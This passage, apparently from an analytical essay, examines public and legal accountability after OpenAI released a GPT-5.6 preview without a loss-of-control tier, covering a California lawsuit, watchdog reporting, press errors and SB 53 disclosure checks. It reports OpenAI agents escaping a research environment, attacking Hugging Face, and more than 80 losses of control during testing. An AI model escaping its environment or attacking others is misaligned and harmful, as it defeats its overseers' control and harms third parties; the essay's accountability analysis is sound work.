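The attack drew a much stronger public response than the missing tiers did. Within four months, it had led to a letter from several states, an investigation and a lawsuit. The attack had a victim and was easy for readers to follow, while the missing tiers were a gap in a technical document. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview without a loss-of-control tier in June, a month before its agents escaped, but the Midas Project did not publish its allegation until September. A tier might not have prevented the attack, but a question in June about why it was missing could at least have drawn attention to the risk in time.

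Attention to the attack lasted partly because new incidents kept coming to light. A single quiet lapse would probably hold public attention for much less time, so a developer could expect to outlast the criticism. By the time the Midas Project objected to the June preview, OpenAI had already released two newer models.

Reporters and watchdogs also depend on what insiders and companies reveal. NPR notes that California counted more than 80 losses of control, which is more than outside researchers had found independently. Without a subpoena, outsiders would have continued to underestimate the problem. The state says that even with a subpoena it received little beyond public information, OpenAI's blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described some of the incidents in general terms. OpenAI disputes that it has failed to cooperate.

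This part of the case comes closest to what Gilson and colleagues want courts to punish. A judge can much more easily establish which documents OpenAI withheld than how carefully it should have tested its models. If the suit produces a fuller record of the incidents, customers and journalists can assess OpenAI better, even if the claims about its safeguards fail.

Publicity can also hurt companies that are candid. NPR reports that California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including incident reports the company had published voluntarily. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. California can answer that it is suing OpenAI partly for withholding information, but a company that disclosed nothing might never have attracted an investigation.

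Reporters and officials also make mistakes. Fortune changed the headline of Nolan's February article to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's denial higher in the text. Forlini's September article states that no section of OpenAI's system cards corresponds to any of the four risk categories, but also reports that OpenAI had rated Astra for cybersecurity, one of the four. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" an experimental model, while California describes agents that escaped from a research environment.

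The figure of 80 is also easy to misread. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint refers to losses of control during testing, which could range from a minor breach of instructions to a serious attack on another company. Readers who assume there were 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face will judge OpenAI too harshly, and false alarms like these weaken the deterrent.

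Watchdogs could avoid some of these problems by making their checks routine. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its risk summaries when it releases a model, so a watchdog could compare them with the developer's framework the same day. If a document were missing or inconsistent, the watchdog could report that beside the exact clause and the developer's reply. Reporters would be less likely to misstate the allegation, and customers would hear about it while still deciding whether to adopt the model.
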